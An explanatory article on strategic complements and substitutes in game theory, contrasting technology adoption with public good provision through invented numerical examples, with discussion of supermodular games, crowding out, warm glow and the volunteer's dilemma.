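# Strategic complements and strategic substitutes: why technology adoption coordinates more readily than public good provision

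## What are strategic complements and substitutes, and what counts as coordinating readily?

In economics and game theory, actions are strategic complements if one person doing more increases what others gain by doing more, and strategic substitutes if it reduces that gain. Joining a messaging system is a typical case of complements, because the system is worth more to a new user when it already has many users, which economists call a network effect. Paying towards a shared flood defence is a typical case of substitutes, because a household behind a good embankment gains little by adding to it. Economists have also applied the two terms to price competition, bank runs, arms races and vaccination, among other things.

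The distinction also underlies the claim that people coordinate more readily on actions that reinforce each other, such as adopting a technology, than on actions that offset each other, such as providing a public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they paid for it. How far this is true depends partly on what "coordinate" means.

### Two examples

Suppose ten households live along a river (the figures are invented). Each can join a local messaging system. Joining costs 6.5, counting the fee and the bother, and gives the household a benefit of 1 for every other household on the system. Each household can also pay 5 to add one metre to a shared embankment. The first metre is worth 10 to every household, whoever paid for it. The second is worth 6, the third 3, the fourth 1, the fifth 0.4, and any further metre nothing.

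The households are the players. What a household ends up with, benefit less cost, is its payoff. The two situations differ in how a household's gain from acting changes with the number of others who act:

| Other households that act | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from joining the messaging system | −6.5 | −5.5 | −4.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Gain from paying for a metre of embankment | +5 | +1 | −2 | −4 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

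A player's best response is the action that gives the highest payoff, given what the others do. For the messaging system, the best response is to join if at least seven others have joined and to stay out otherwise, so the tipping point lies between six and seven. For the embankment, a household's best response is to pay if at most one other household is paying.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. The messaging system has two equilibria. If every household is in, one that left would lose 2.5, and if every household is out, one that joined alone would lose 6.5. The embankment has 45, one for each pair of households that could pay while the other eight do not.

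The efficient outcome is the one with the highest total payoff for the group. For the messaging system, this is everyone adopting, which gives a total of 25 and is also an equilibrium. For the embankment, it is four metres, which gives a total of 180, compared with 150 at the two metres built in equilibrium. The fourth metre costs 5 and is worth 1 to each of ten households, so the group gains from it, but no household will spend 5 to get 1. The eight households that pay nothing in equilibrium are free riding, meaning they enjoy the good while others pay for it.

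Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues (2006), in *Network Games*, analyse a game like the messaging system, with a fixed benefit for each neighbour who acts and a fixed cost of acting. The embankment is a lumpy version of a public good in Jackson and Zenou (2012), in *Games on Networks*, where the benefit depends on total contributions and each further unit adds less than the last.

### The 1985 definition

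The terms come from the study of firms. Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer wanted to know how a firm's conduct in one market affects its profits in a second. One way is by changing the firm's own costs in the second market, which leads its rivals there to adjust what they do. Whether this helps or hurts the firm depends on which way they adjust. *Multimarket Oligopoly*, the 1983 working-paper version of their 1985 article, defined the terms using marginal profitability, the extra profit a competitor would get from playing a little more aggressively, by cutting its price or raising its output. The firms' actions are strategic complements if more aggressive play by one firm raises that extra profit for its competitors, and strategic substitutes if it lowers it.

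In symbols, let u(a, b) be a player's payoff when the player chooses a and the others choose b. The gain from doing slightly more is the derivative ∂u/∂a. The definition concerns how that gain changes when b goes up, which is the cross-partial derivative:

- strategic complements: ∂²u/∂a∂b > 0
- strategic substitutes: ∂²u/∂a∂b < 0

The slope of the best response follows from the cross-partial. At a player's best choice of a, ∂u/∂a is zero. If b rises and the cross-partial is positive, ∂u/∂a becomes positive, and the player increases a until it returns to zero. If the cross-partial is negative, the player reduces a instead. Cooper and John (1988), who applied the 1985 idea to macroeconomics in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, give the slope as −(∂²u/∂a∂b)/(∂²u/∂a²). They assume diminishing returns to a player's own action, which makes the denominator negative. The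 slope therefore has the same sign as the cross-partial, so best responses slope up for complements and down for substitutes. In Jackson and Zenou's public good the slope is exactly −1, meaning a player supplies one unit less for every unit the neighbours supply, until the player supplies nothing. Economists call this reduction crowding out.

Yes-or-no choices, such as whether to join, don't vary smoothly, so they need a definition that doesn't use derivatives. The test is whether the payoff from acting minus the payoff from not acting rises or falls as more of the others act. This difference rises along the messaging row of the table and never rises along the embankment row. Jackson and Zenou show that a single threshold then describes the best response. With complements, a player acts when the number of others acting is above the threshold, and with substitutes, when it is below. Extending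 this comparison to actions with many levels or several dimensions leads to the supermodular game, the general mathematical form of a game of strategic complements.

The definition depends on which action counts as "more". Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, point out that a two-player game of substitutes becomes a game of complements if one player's scale is reversed. Two neighbours sharing an embankment would qualify if "high" meant paying more for one of them and paying less for the other. This does not work for a group of ten, because at least two players would have to share a direction and their actions would still be substitutes. Vives and Vravosinos also warn that an analyst who may pick the ordering after seeing the equilibria can make most games look like complements, and the label then has very little predictive value. The natural ordering is the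 useful one here, with joining counted as more than staying out and paying as more than not paying.

### Spillovers, and a false friend from consumer theory

With both the messaging system and the embankment, each household that acts makes the others better off, so this benefit does not explain why the messaging system goes well and the embankment goes badly. A new member is worth 1 to everyone already on the system, and the third metre of embankment is worth 3 to each of the nine households that did not pay for it.

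This effect of one player's action on another's payoff is the spillover. It is the first derivative ∂u/∂b, and its sign does not depend on the sign of the cross-partial. Cooper and John describe spillovers as interaction at the level of payoffs and complementarity as interaction at the level of strategies. In *Networks*, Jackson, Rogers and Zenou (2016) illustrate the difference with studying and crime. Both are complements among friends, since a friend who does more of either raises the return to doing it oneself. But studying benefits others and crime harms them, so a government would want to subsidise studying and suppress crime. Substitutes can also have spillovers of either sign, and those of the flood defence and vaccination are positive.

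Strategic complements and substitutes are also easily confused with complementary and substitute goods. Printers and ink are complementary goods because a buyer who has one wants the other, while two brands of coffee are substitute goods. Those terms describe how a buyer's demand for one product depends on another, whereas the strategic terms describe how one player's action changes another player's incentive. Substitute goods can therefore have prices that are strategic complements. When one coffee firm raises its price, some of its customers switch to the rival, which can then profitably charge more too. Vives and Vravosinos call this a classic case, though they note that not every such market fits it. In the evidence they cite from Belgian manufacturing, large firms' prices were strong strategic complements, while small firms showed no such pattern. Bulow and colleagues found that both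 price competition and quantity competition could produce either strategic complements or strategic substitutes, depending on the shape of demand.

### Five tests of "coordinates more readily"

The claim under examination is that groups coordinate more readily when their actions are strategic complements than when they are strategic substitutes. The intuition is that other people's responses amplify a push in the right direction when actions are complements and dampen it when they are substitutes. But "more readily" could mean at least five things, and the river households show that a group can coordinate readily in one sense but not in another.

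1. Is the efficient outcome an equilibrium? If it isn't, somebody always has a reason to abandon it. Everyone joining the messaging system passes, and four metres of embankment fails. Complementarity alone does not earn the pass, however. Cooper and John show that where players choose a level of effort and spillovers are present, an equilibrium away from the limits of the scale is inefficient, because each player stops when the private gain runs out and ignores what a little more would do for the rest. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, observe that this can hold even for the best equilibrium of a game of complements. The messaging system escapes because joining is all or nothing, and once all ten are in there is nothing further to do.

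2. Do the players reach any equilibrium at all? Suppose that each household responds every year to what the others did the year before. If nobody paid for the embankment last year, all ten pay this year, then none the next, and so on for ever. If they decide one at a time, they settle at two metres. For games of complements Milgrom and Roberts proved that a very broad class of learning processes ends up somewhere between the lowest equilibrium and the highest. That is a strong result when the two are close together. For the messaging system they are nobody and everybody, so it rules out nothing.

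3. Do the players reach the better equilibrium? Everyone joining is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, since it gives each household 2.5 where the other gives zero. Staying out is nonetheless the safer choice. A household with no idea what its neighbours will do, and which gives each of them an even chance of joining, expects 4.5 others on the system and a loss of 2. That makes nobody joining the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one whose action is the better choice for a player quite unsure about the others. The embankment poses a different problem: every equilibrium gives the same total, and the households disagree only about which two should pay.

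4. How fast do they get there? A group may be certain to arrive at a good outcome and still take decades about it. Speed also depends on how far there is to travel, and on whether players respond all at once or in turn, so a count of rounds in one setting does not carry over easily to another.

5. Does the outcome survive mistakes? Suppose that all ten households are on the messaging system and that, as before, they all respond to the previous round. If two leave by accident, they come back. If three leave at once, the system unravels within two more rounds. Going the other way, eight households would have to join by accident in the same round to get it started. Jackson and Zenou explain what follows over a long period in which such accidents are rare but always possible: a group like this one spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium, with nobody on the system. The embankment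 is sturdier in this respect, at least when households respond in turn. If one of the two payers lapses, any of the others now gains 1 by stepping in.

In this example, complements do better on the first test and worse on the fifth, but different figures would have changed some of the results. With a joining cost of 2, for instance, joining would be both the better choice and the safer one. Most studies address only one or two of the tests. An experiment that counts how many groups end up at the better equilibrium addresses the third test but may not address the fourth. The sections below therefore sort the theory, experiments and field evidence by test, and do not count a success on one test as a success on the others.

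### Typical cases and exceptions

In this argument, "technology adoption" stands for a typical case of strategic complements and "public good" for a typical case of strategic substitutes. Jackson and Zenou likewise list the adoption of a technology among the complements and local public goods among the substitutes. Milgrom and Roberts write slightly more cautiously that when more users connect to a communication system, or more manufacturers adopt an interface standard, the return to others of doing the same "often rises".

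Technology adoption often involves strategic complements, but not always. Trying out an unfamiliar technique is a step towards adopting it, and a farmer whose neighbour has already run the trial can ask how it went instead of running another. Jackson and Zenou treat this kind of experimentation as a case of strategic substitutes, with the same mathematics as the embankment.

Contributions to a public good can also be complements. Galeotti and colleagues consider a good whose benefit depends on the sum of all contributions. Contributions are substitutes if each further unit adds less than the last, and complements if each adds more. In the embankment example, the table applies when the ten households raise one common wall. If each household instead had to build the stretch in front of its own house, and water came in for everyone over the lowest stretch, their contributions would be complements.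 A household would gain nothing by building high next to a neighbour who had built nothing, but would have good reason to build high once the other nine had finished.

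## Why can adopters of a technology settle on a common choice?

Ten firms each decide whether to adopt a new standard for exchanging orders and invoices (the figures are again invented). Adopting costs a firm 4.5 and earns it 1 for each other firm that adopts. Not adopting yields 0. If b of the other nine firms adopt, a firm gains b − 4.5 by adopting, so its best response is to adopt if at least five others do and to stay out otherwise.

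This game has two equilibria in which no firm chooses at random. If nobody adopts, every firm gets 0, and a firm that adopted alone would lose 4.5. If all ten adopt, each gets 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, and a firm that dropped out would get 0. The total of 45 is the most the group can reach, so the efficient outcome is an equilibrium. No number of adopters in between is an equilibrium, because with one to five, each adopter would do better by dropping out, and with six to nine, each remaining firm would do better by adopting.

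The cost is exactly half of the nine possible partners. A firm that gives each of the others an even chance of adopting expects to break even, so neither equilibrium is the safer one, as staying out was for the messaging system. Where the firms end up depends on where they start. Suppose that all ten respond in each round to what the others did in the last:

| Adopters now | Gain to an adopter from staying in | Gain to an outsider from joining | Adopters next round |
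|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +0.5 | +1.5 | 10 |
| 5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 5 (the other five) |
| 4 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

A group that starts with six adopters reaches ten in a single round, one that starts with four falls to zero, and both then stay there. With five adopters, the adopters and outsiders switch choices every round indefinitely, but only because everyone moves at once. If one firm reconsiders at a time, the first to move determines the outcome, because an outsider who joins makes six adopters and an adopter who leaves makes four. Cimini, Castellano and Sánchez (2014), in *Dynamics to equilibrium in Network Games*, simulate a coordination game with a payoff of the same form and let only a tenth of the players reconsider in each round. They did this to avoid two-round loops in games of substitutes, but it would also break the loop at five.

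### Why no firm stays the odd one out

In both equilibria every firm makes the same choice, which follows from a general result in Vives and Vravosinos. If identical players choose along a single scale, and a higher choice by one player strictly raises the others' gain from choosing higher, then every equilibrium without randomisation is symmetric.

Suppose that in some equilibrium one of the ten firms, A, adopts and another, B, does not. Both face the same choices by the other eight firms, but B also faces an adopter in A, while A faces a non-adopter in B. B's gain from adopting is therefore exactly 1 larger than A's. If adopting is a best response for A, B would also gain by adopting, so staying out cannot be a best response for B.

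For the embankment, the same comparison gives the opposite result. A household that sees a neighbour paying has less reason to pay than the neighbour has, so an uneven outcome can persist, and all 45 equilibria are uneven. Adopters only have to settle which common choice to make, not who does what.

### The highest and the lowest equilibrium

The general theory extends the test for yes-or-no choices to any two actions where one is higher than the other. The payoff from the higher action minus the payoff from the lower one must not fall when the other players do more. Economists call this condition increasing differences. If an action has several parts, as when a firm chooses how many plants and how many suppliers to connect, more of one part must also not lower the firm's gain from more of another. A game that meets these conditions, along with some technical ones on continuity and the set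 of actions, is supermodular.

Best responses then rise as the others do more, as they do with smooth payoffs, because a high action that is better than a lower one when the others do little is still better when they do more. If a player has several best responses, the largest and the smallest never fall as the others do more.

An equilibrium is a fixed point of these best responses, meaning that the actions don't change when everyone responds to them. To find one, we can start every player at the highest action and have each switch to their best response, taking the largest if there is a tie. Nobody can go higher, so each action stays the same or falls. The best responses to these lower actions are the same or lower again. Since the actions never rise and can't fall below the lowest one available, they eventually settle at a point where everyone is responding optimally to everyone else.

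That resting point is also the largest equilibrium. The sequence starts at the top of the scale, so it starts at or above every other equilibrium. Best responses rise with others' actions, and the best response to equilibrium actions is those same actions, so each step stays at or above every other equilibrium. By the same reasoning, a sequence that starts at the bottom of the scale rises to the smallest equilibrium.

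Donald Topkis showed in 1979 that these games have a largest and a smallest equilibrium. Vives (1990) analysed the existence and order of equilibria without the usual assumption that payoffs are quasiconcave, which roughly means that each player's payoff has a single peak in their own action. Milgrom and Roberts use Alfred Tarski's fixed-point theorem, which requires only that best responses preserve order. The theory applies to yes-or-no adoption because it requires neither smooth payoffs nor continuous actions.

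With ten identical firms, the sequence stops where it starts, because all adopting and none adopting are already equilibria. It can move if three of the firms have higher costs, say 9.5, 8.5 and 7.5, while the other seven still pay 4.5. If all ten start as adopters, the firm with a cost of 9.5 has nine other adopters, loses 0.5 and leaves. The firm with a cost of 8.5 then has eight others and leaves, after which the firm with a cost of 7.5 has seven others and leaves. The remaining seven have six others each, gain 1.5 and stay. The largest equilibrium therefore has seven adopters, and the smallest still has none.

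The firms could have reached the same upper limit by reasoning alone. The firm with the highest adoption cost would lose by adopting no matter what the others did, so everyone can rule it out. The firm with the next-highest cost can then have at most eight partners, so it can be ruled out for the same reason, and so on. Milgrom and Roberts prove that the two procedures always agree in a supermodular game. Repeatedly crossing out strategies that do worse than some alternative in every case leaves a range whose ends are the largest and smallest equilibria.

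### Why learning ends up between them

Real firms may neither reason this far nor simply assume that last year's figures will repeat. Milgrom and Roberts complain that the rule of responding to the last round "attributes extreme foolishness to the players", who can keep making the same wrong forecast without noticing, as in the five-and-five loop. They therefore assume much less about how players learn. They require only that each player eventually choose an action that the others' recent play could justify, or one within the range of such actions. An action is justified if no alternative would have done better against every combination of actions in the range of recent play. Responding to the last round, responding to the average of all past rounds and updating beliefs by Bayes' rule all meet this requirement.

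The proof narrows the range of possible play step by step. At first, players could choose anything from the bottom to the top of the scale. Once their choices are justifiable, nobody chooses more than the best response to everyone else choosing the top, or less than the best response to everyone else choosing the bottom. Eventually all recent play falls within this narrower range, so the limits tighten again. They follow the same two sequences as before, one falling toward the largest equilibrium and the other rising toward the smallest.

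If the two coincide, every such process leads to the single equilibrium from any starting point. This does not hold for games in general. Milgrom and Roberts cite Lloyd Shapley's 1964 result that players who respond to the average of past play can cycle forever. But the theorem does not rule out any outcome for the ten identical firms or the messaging system.

A result that Vives and Vravosinos credit to Vives is more useful here because it accounts for the starting point. If every player's best response is at or above their current choice, simultaneous responses rise steadily to an equilibrium, and if every best response is at or below it, they fall steadily to one. Starting with six adopters meets the first condition, and starting with four meets the second. Starting with five meets neither, because half the firms want to move up and half down.

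The same logic explains how a small change can spread. In the version with three costly firms, adoption settled at seven firms. If every firm's cost then falls by 1, the cut alone leads only one more firm to adopt, because its cost is now 6.5 and seven others have adopted. With eight adopters, the firm with a cost of 7.5 adopts too, and with nine, so does the last firm. Two of the three newcomers would have stayed out if the others had not adopted.

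Cooper and John call this a multiplier and give its size for actions that vary smoothly. Let ρ be the slope of a player's best response when all the others change their actions together. If something leads one player to do one unit more, the group's total eventually rises by 1/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5 the total rises by 2, and with ρ = −0.5, a case of substitutes, it rises by only two-thirds. They also show that there can be several symmetric equilibria only if the slope reaches at least 1 somewhere, so complementarity alone is not enough. In the ten-firm game, a firm's best response jumps from staying out to adopting when the number of other adopters rises from four to five, which is as steep as a response can be.

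### Why everyone prefers the higher equilibrium

Ranking the equilibria requires positive spillovers as well as increasing differences. Positive spillovers mean that a player is never hurt when others do more. Suppose that all firms but one move from their low-equilibrium actions to their high-equilibrium actions. The remaining firm keeps its low action and is no worse off, because of the spillovers. In the high equilibrium, that firm plays its best response, which is at least as good for it as keeping the low action. The high equilibrium is therefore at least as good for this firm as the low one, and the same reasoning applies to every other firm. For example, one of the ten firms gets 0 if it stays out, whether or not the other nine adopt, and 4.5 if it adopts alongside them.

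Cooper and John use calculus to reach the same ranking for a group choosing effort levels. When a player's effort is already the best response to the others' effort, a small change in it has no first-order effect on the player's payoff. Along the best response, the payoff therefore changes only through the others' effort, and with positive spillovers it rises at every step from the lower equilibrium to the higher. Cooper and John call being at the lower equilibrium a coordination failure, because everybody would gain from moving together but nobody gains from moving alone.

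The ranking is a large part of why adopters have an easier task than many other groups, because it means they agree on which common choice to aim for. They still need a reason to expect one another to aim for it.

### Firms that toss a coin

The ten firms have one further equilibrium, in which each adopts with probability one half. Each firm then expects 4.5 adopters among the other nine. Adopting and staying out both yield 0 on average, so no firm can gain by changing its strategy. This would be a poor outcome, because the industry would be split at random and the average payoff would be no higher than if nobody had adopted.

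Echenique and Edlin (2004), in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements*, prove that an equilibrium in which at least two players randomise is unstable when the complementarity is strict. They assume that players respond to their current beliefs without trying to influence later rounds, and that players do not lower their forecasts after seeing others do at least as much as they had thought possible.

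If every firm comes to believe that each of the others will adopt with probability 0.51, it expects 4.59 other adopters and a gain of 0.09 from adopting. All ten firms therefore stop tossing a coin and adopt outright. Each then sees nine others adopt, which strengthens its belief that others will adopt. If the believed probability is instead 0.49, the same process leads to no firm adopting. In a game of substitutes, a belief that others would do more would lead everyone to do less.

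Chance alone can produce the error. When ten firms each toss a coin to decide whether to adopt, six or more adopt about 38 per cent of the time, and four or fewer adopt equally often. If the firms respond to what they have just seen, either result leads them to a common choice in the next round. Only a five–five split, which happens about 25 per cent of the time, leaves them undecided.

Echenique and Edlin show that mixed equilibria remain unstable even if firms do not deliberately randomise and their choices only look random because they differ in small ways that their rivals cannot observe. Defenders of mixed equilibria often interpret them this way. The finding holds provided that the hidden differences are small compared with the error in beliefs. Echenique (2003), in *Mixed equilibria in games of strategic complementarities*, found that where each player chooses along a single scale,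 the largest and smallest equilibria involve no randomising, even when mixed equilibria are included. Randomising therefore does not widen the range of outcomes in these games.

### Network effects in a market

In the example of the ten firms, no seller sets a price. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro 1985) studies network effects in a market with competing suppliers. Network effects came from direct contact between users on the messaging system, but they can also arise indirectly. A computer is worth more when many people own one, because a large base of owners attracts software writers, and a car is easier to get repaired if enough others have bought the model to support a network of mechanics.

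In their model, a buyer will pay up to r + v(y) for a product whose network the buyer expects to have y users. Here r is the product's value without a network, which differs from buyer to buyer, and v(y) is the value of the network, which grows with y at a decreasing rate. Buyers form their expectations, suppliers then decide how much to sell, and prices adjust. In equilibrium, the expectations are correct.

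If all n suppliers' products work together, there is a single network, and total sales z satisfy

z = (n/(n + 1)) × (A + v(z)),

where A is the highest value of r, net of production cost. Katz and Shapiro assume that A is positive, so some buyers want the product even if they expect no network at all. The right-hand side therefore starts above zero, and because v flattens out, z catches up with it exactly once. The market has one equilibrium, and it is not zero. The ten firms differ from these buyers in that none of them would adopt alone, which is what keeps zero alive as an equilibrium.

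If the products do not work together, buyers' expectations can decide the outcome. People who expect one supplier to dominate will pay more for its product, and it then does dominate. With the same costs and tastes, other expectations can leave several suppliers in the market. Making the products compatible would remove this dependence on expectations, but Katz and Shapiro find that suppliers with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist compatibility, even where it would raise total welfare. Milgrom and Roberts list Katz and Shapiro's later paper on technology adoption, from 1986, among the games with strategic complements.

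### When firms choose in turn

The arguments so far rule out neither of two common choices, even though the firms all prefer the same one. In Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), that preference determines the outcome because firms decide one after another. Every firm knows every other firm's payoffs and sees all earlier choices. If each firm would rather have everyone on the new standard than everyone on the old, they all switch.

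The argument works backwards from the last firm to choose.

1. Suppose that all the others have switched. If the last firm switches too, everyone is on the new standard. If it does not, it is alone on the old one, which is no better than having everyone there. It prefers the new standard to that, so it switches.

2. The next-to-last firm, seeing that all before it have switched, can work this out. By switching it brings about the outcome with everyone on the new standard. By staying, the most it can hope for is what it would get with everyone on the old one. So it switches.

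3. Each earlier firm reasons in the same way about those behind it. The first firm knows that by switching it will set off the whole chain, and that no result of staying put could be as good.

The ten firms show how the chain holds together even if somebody breaks ranks. Let them choose in a fixed order, once each. The tenth firm adopts if it sees at least five adopters. The ninth needs to see only four, because its own adoption makes five and brings in the tenth, which gives it five partners. The eighth needs three for the same reason. Continuing backwards gives the number of earlier adopters that each firm needs to see:

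| Position in the order | 10th | 9th | 8th | 7th | 6th | 5th or earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier adopters needed | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The fifth firm would adopt even if the first four had stayed out, because the five after it would follow, giving it a gain of 0.5. The fourth can then count on six followers, the third on seven, the second on eight and the first on nine. The first firm therefore adopts, expecting a gain of 4.5, and every later firm adopts too. Universal non-adoption was an equilibrium when the firms chose simultaneously, but it is not the outcome when they choose in turn. The remaining firms still adopt after up to four unexpected refusals, wherever in the order these fall. Five refusals would stop adoption if they came from the first five firms, since the sixth would then have no earlier adopters to join.

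This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect adopters to reach the better equilibrium. It requires no agreement, leader or subsidy, only that firms have foresight and choose one after another.

### What the firms have to share, know and see

The bandwagon depends on the firms ranking the two standards the same way. Suppose one of the ten is well served by the old standard and gets 0.6 from every other firm that remains on it. It earns 5.4 if nobody adopts the new standard and 4.5 if everybody does. Its actions are still complements to the others', and it will adopt once they have, but it ends up 0.9 worse off than if nobody had adopted. Milgrom and Roberts point out that technology adoption can divide users in this way. Those whom the old technology served badly most prefer the equilibrium with the most adoption, while those whom it served well least prefer it. If all ten firms were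 like this one, they would have no reason to start adopting.

The firms must also know one another's payoffs. The first to adopt gains 4.5 if all nine others follow and loses 4.5 if none does. If it considers only these two outcomes, it needs to believe that the first is at least as likely as the second. A firm that doesn't know whether its rivals' costs are 4.5 or 9.5 may well doubt this. Ten firms that would all gain if they all adopted can then each wait for another to start, which economists call excess inertia.

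Finally, each choice must be visible and hard to reverse. Later firms cannot respond to an adoption they don't notice, and they cannot rely much on one that can be quietly undone. If the ten firms decide without seeing one another's choices, they are back in the simultaneous game, where each firm does best by doing what the others do. They may expect everyone to adopt because they know they all prefer that outcome, but the equilibrium conditions alone do not rule out everyone staying out.

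## Why do contributors to a public good hold back when others give?

Ten neighbours can each buy any amount of street lighting (the figures are again invented). Each unit costs its buyer 8 and benefits all ten. If they buy G units in total, each neighbour values the lighting at 10G − G²/2, so a little more lighting is worth 10 − G per unit to each of them.

An extra unit of the good is worth 10 − G to a neighbour, where G is the total provided, and costs 8, so each neighbour wants the total to reach 2 and go no further. If the others give 0.5, the best response is to give 1.5. If they give 1.5, it is to give 0.5, and if they give 2 or more, it is to give nothing. Crowding out is therefore one for one until the others' contributions reach 2, with each unit they add reducing the neighbour's own contribution by one unit. The neighbours hold back because a unit somebody else buys benefits them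 as much as one they buy themselves, and costs them nothing.

A further unit of lighting is worth 10(10 − G) to the group, so the group gains from more lighting until 10(10 − G) = 8, at a total of 9.2. The group payoff is then 423.2, compared with 164 at a total of 2. The gap between the best total and what the neighbours provide widens as the group grows. The best total is 6 for two neighbours and 9.92 for a hundred, but in both cases they stop at 2.

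Any division of the 2 units is an equilibrium. If each neighbour gives 0.2, each ends up with 16.4. If one neighbour gives all 2, that neighbour ends up with 2 and the other nine with 18 each, but the sole giver would get 0 by stopping. A small difference in tastes can leave only one equilibrium. If one neighbour wants a total of 2.1 while the rest still want 2, that neighbour gives all 2.1 units.

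As with the embankment, whether the group settles depends on timing. If nobody has given anything and all ten respond at once, each gives 2, then nothing, and the total swings between 20 and 0 forever. Starting close to an equilibrium doesn't prevent the swings. If everyone gives 0.21 instead of 0.2, the next gifts are 0.11 each, then 1.01, then nothing, because each round multiplies the difference from 0.2 by nine and reverses its sign, until gifts reach zero.

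If the neighbours respond in turn without looking ahead, the first gives 2 and the rest give nothing because the lighting is already there, so the total stays at 2. If they look ahead, the last neighbour pays instead. That neighbour will make up whatever is missing from 2, so everyone earlier does best by giving nothing. Foresight led firms to adopt early so that later firms would follow, but it leads neighbours to leave the cost to those who decide after them.

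### Moving money among the givers

The ten neighbours want a total of 2 however rich they are, but most donors would give more if they had more. The standard model of private giving allows for this. Its best-known result is that moving money from one contributor to another may not change the supply of the public good. According to *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019), Peter Warr established this result in 1983, and *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) generalised it.

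Two people, A and B, each have 12 to divide between private spending and a public good. Each person's payoff is their private spending multiplied by the total supply of the good. Each person's options depend on their own money plus the other's gift, and their payoff is highest when the total supply is half that sum. In equilibrium, each gives 4 and keeps 8, so the total supply is 8, which is half of 12 + 4.

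Suppose A and B each have 12 and give 4, and then 2 is transferred from A to B. If A gives 2 less and B gives 2 more, A has 10 and sees a gift of 6, while B has 14 and sees a gift of 2. Each person's money plus the other's gift still adds up to 16, so both face the same choice as before. They still want a total of 8 for the good and 8 left over for each of them, so the transfer changes only how much each gives. A tax works the same way. If the government takes 1 from each and spends the 2 on the good, each gives 3 instead of 4, and the total is still 8.

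The result holds only while the set of contributors stays the same. A gave 4 at the start, so A can absorb a loss of less than 4 by giving less. If A loses 6, A stops giving, B gives half of its 18, and the supply rises to 9. Taking another 2 from A and spending it on the good then raises the supply by 1, because B cuts back by only 1.

Transferring money from people who do not contribute to someone who does can leave everyone better off, a result Faias and colleagues attribute to Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler. Suppose one person has 18 and four people have 6 each, all with the payoffs above. Only the rich person gives, and the supply is 9. If each of the four poorer people gives the rich person 1, the supply rises to 11. Each poorer person's payoff rises from 6 × 9 = 54 to 5 × 11 = 55, and the rich person gains as well. No poorer person would make the transfer alone, because they gain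 only if all four do it.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian also found that, under very weak assumptions, their model has a single equilibrium, whereas the ten neighbours have any number of them. The difference arises because a donor in their model who has given a great deal has less wealth left and becomes less willing to give, which determines who gives how much, while the neighbours never become less willing in this way. In the version that Faias and colleagues prove, a person's desired total rises with wealth, and they note that without this assumption neutrality survives but uniqueness does not.

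### Incomplete crowding out and the warm glow

Economists who have measured crowding out, both in donations and in the laboratory, have usually found that it is incomplete, meaning that donors withdraw less than a dollar for each dollar that others or the government put in. The model also predicts far too few donors. James Andreoni showed in 1988 that, in the model, only the richest people contribute when there are many potential contributors. Yet about 9.2 million people in the United States give blood each year and more than 20 million worldwide have joined bone marrow registries, according to figures collected in *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017).

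Andreoni's 1990 explanation is that people get private satisfaction, called warm glow, from the act of giving as well as from the public good it pays for. Someone else's gift can provide the public good but not the warm glow, so it is not a perfect substitute for giving oneself.

How much this changes depends on how the glow fades. Suppose each of the ten neighbours values the glow from the first bit of giving at 1 per unit, and this falls to 1 − x after they have given x. Each neighbour then gives until (10 − G) + (1 − x) = 8, so x = 3 − G. All ten must therefore give the same amount, about 0.27, and there is now a single equilibrium, with a total of 2.73. If an outsider donates one unit, the neighbours together still withdraw 0.91 of it. Each would cut their gift by only half a unit if the other nine kept giving the same amount, but all ten cut their gifts. For the group to withdraw only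 half a unit, the glow would have to start higher and fade ten times as fast, so that people gave a more or less fixed amount and paid little attention to the total.

### The quarrel over who acts

Street lighting can be supplied in any quantity, but some tasks need only one person, such as reporting a broken traffic signal. Andreas Diekmann modelled this in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each of n people either acts or doesn't. If at least one acts, everyone gets a benefit b, and each person who acts incurs a cost c, smaller than b. If nobody acts, everyone gets 0. The benefit is a simple case of a best-shot good, whose level depends on the largest single contribution.

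There are n equilibria in which one particular person acts and the rest do not. As with the embankment, people disagree only about who should act. People who are alike and cannot talk have no way to choose among these equilibria, so theorists usually study the one equilibrium that treats everyone the same, in which each person acts with probability p.

Nobody randomises unless both choices pay equally well. Acting gives b − c for certain. Not acting gives b if at least one of the other n − 1 acts, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. So

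b − c = b × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹), which means (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/b.

For nobody at all to act, all n people must stay put, which happens with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

With a cost of half the benefit, the results are:

| Group size | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given person acts | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| Chance that nobody acts | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

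As expected, each person acts less often in a larger group. More surprisingly, the second row shows that a larger group is also less likely to include even one volunteer. This is because a person is indifferent between acting and not acting only if the chance that all the *others* fail to act is c/b, here one half, whatever the size of the group. The chance that nobody acts is that half multiplied by the person's own chance of not acting. In a large group, the person's own chance of not acting is close to 1, so the chance that nobody acts is close to one half.

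The payoffs are also low, since each person expects only b − c, the same as from acting for certain. With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 5, ten people expect a total of 50, compared with 95 if exactly one acted. Randomising was also a bad outcome for the ten firms, but they could move to an equilibrium in which all made the same choice. Here, neither everyone acting nor everyone holding back is an equilibrium.

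Real groups do better than the theory predicts, especially large ones. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, ran the game in the laboratory with groups of 2 to 12 people. Volunteering cost 0.2 and raised everyone's payoff from 0.2 to 1, so the cost was a quarter of the benefit. People volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. But larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer, the opposite of the prediction.

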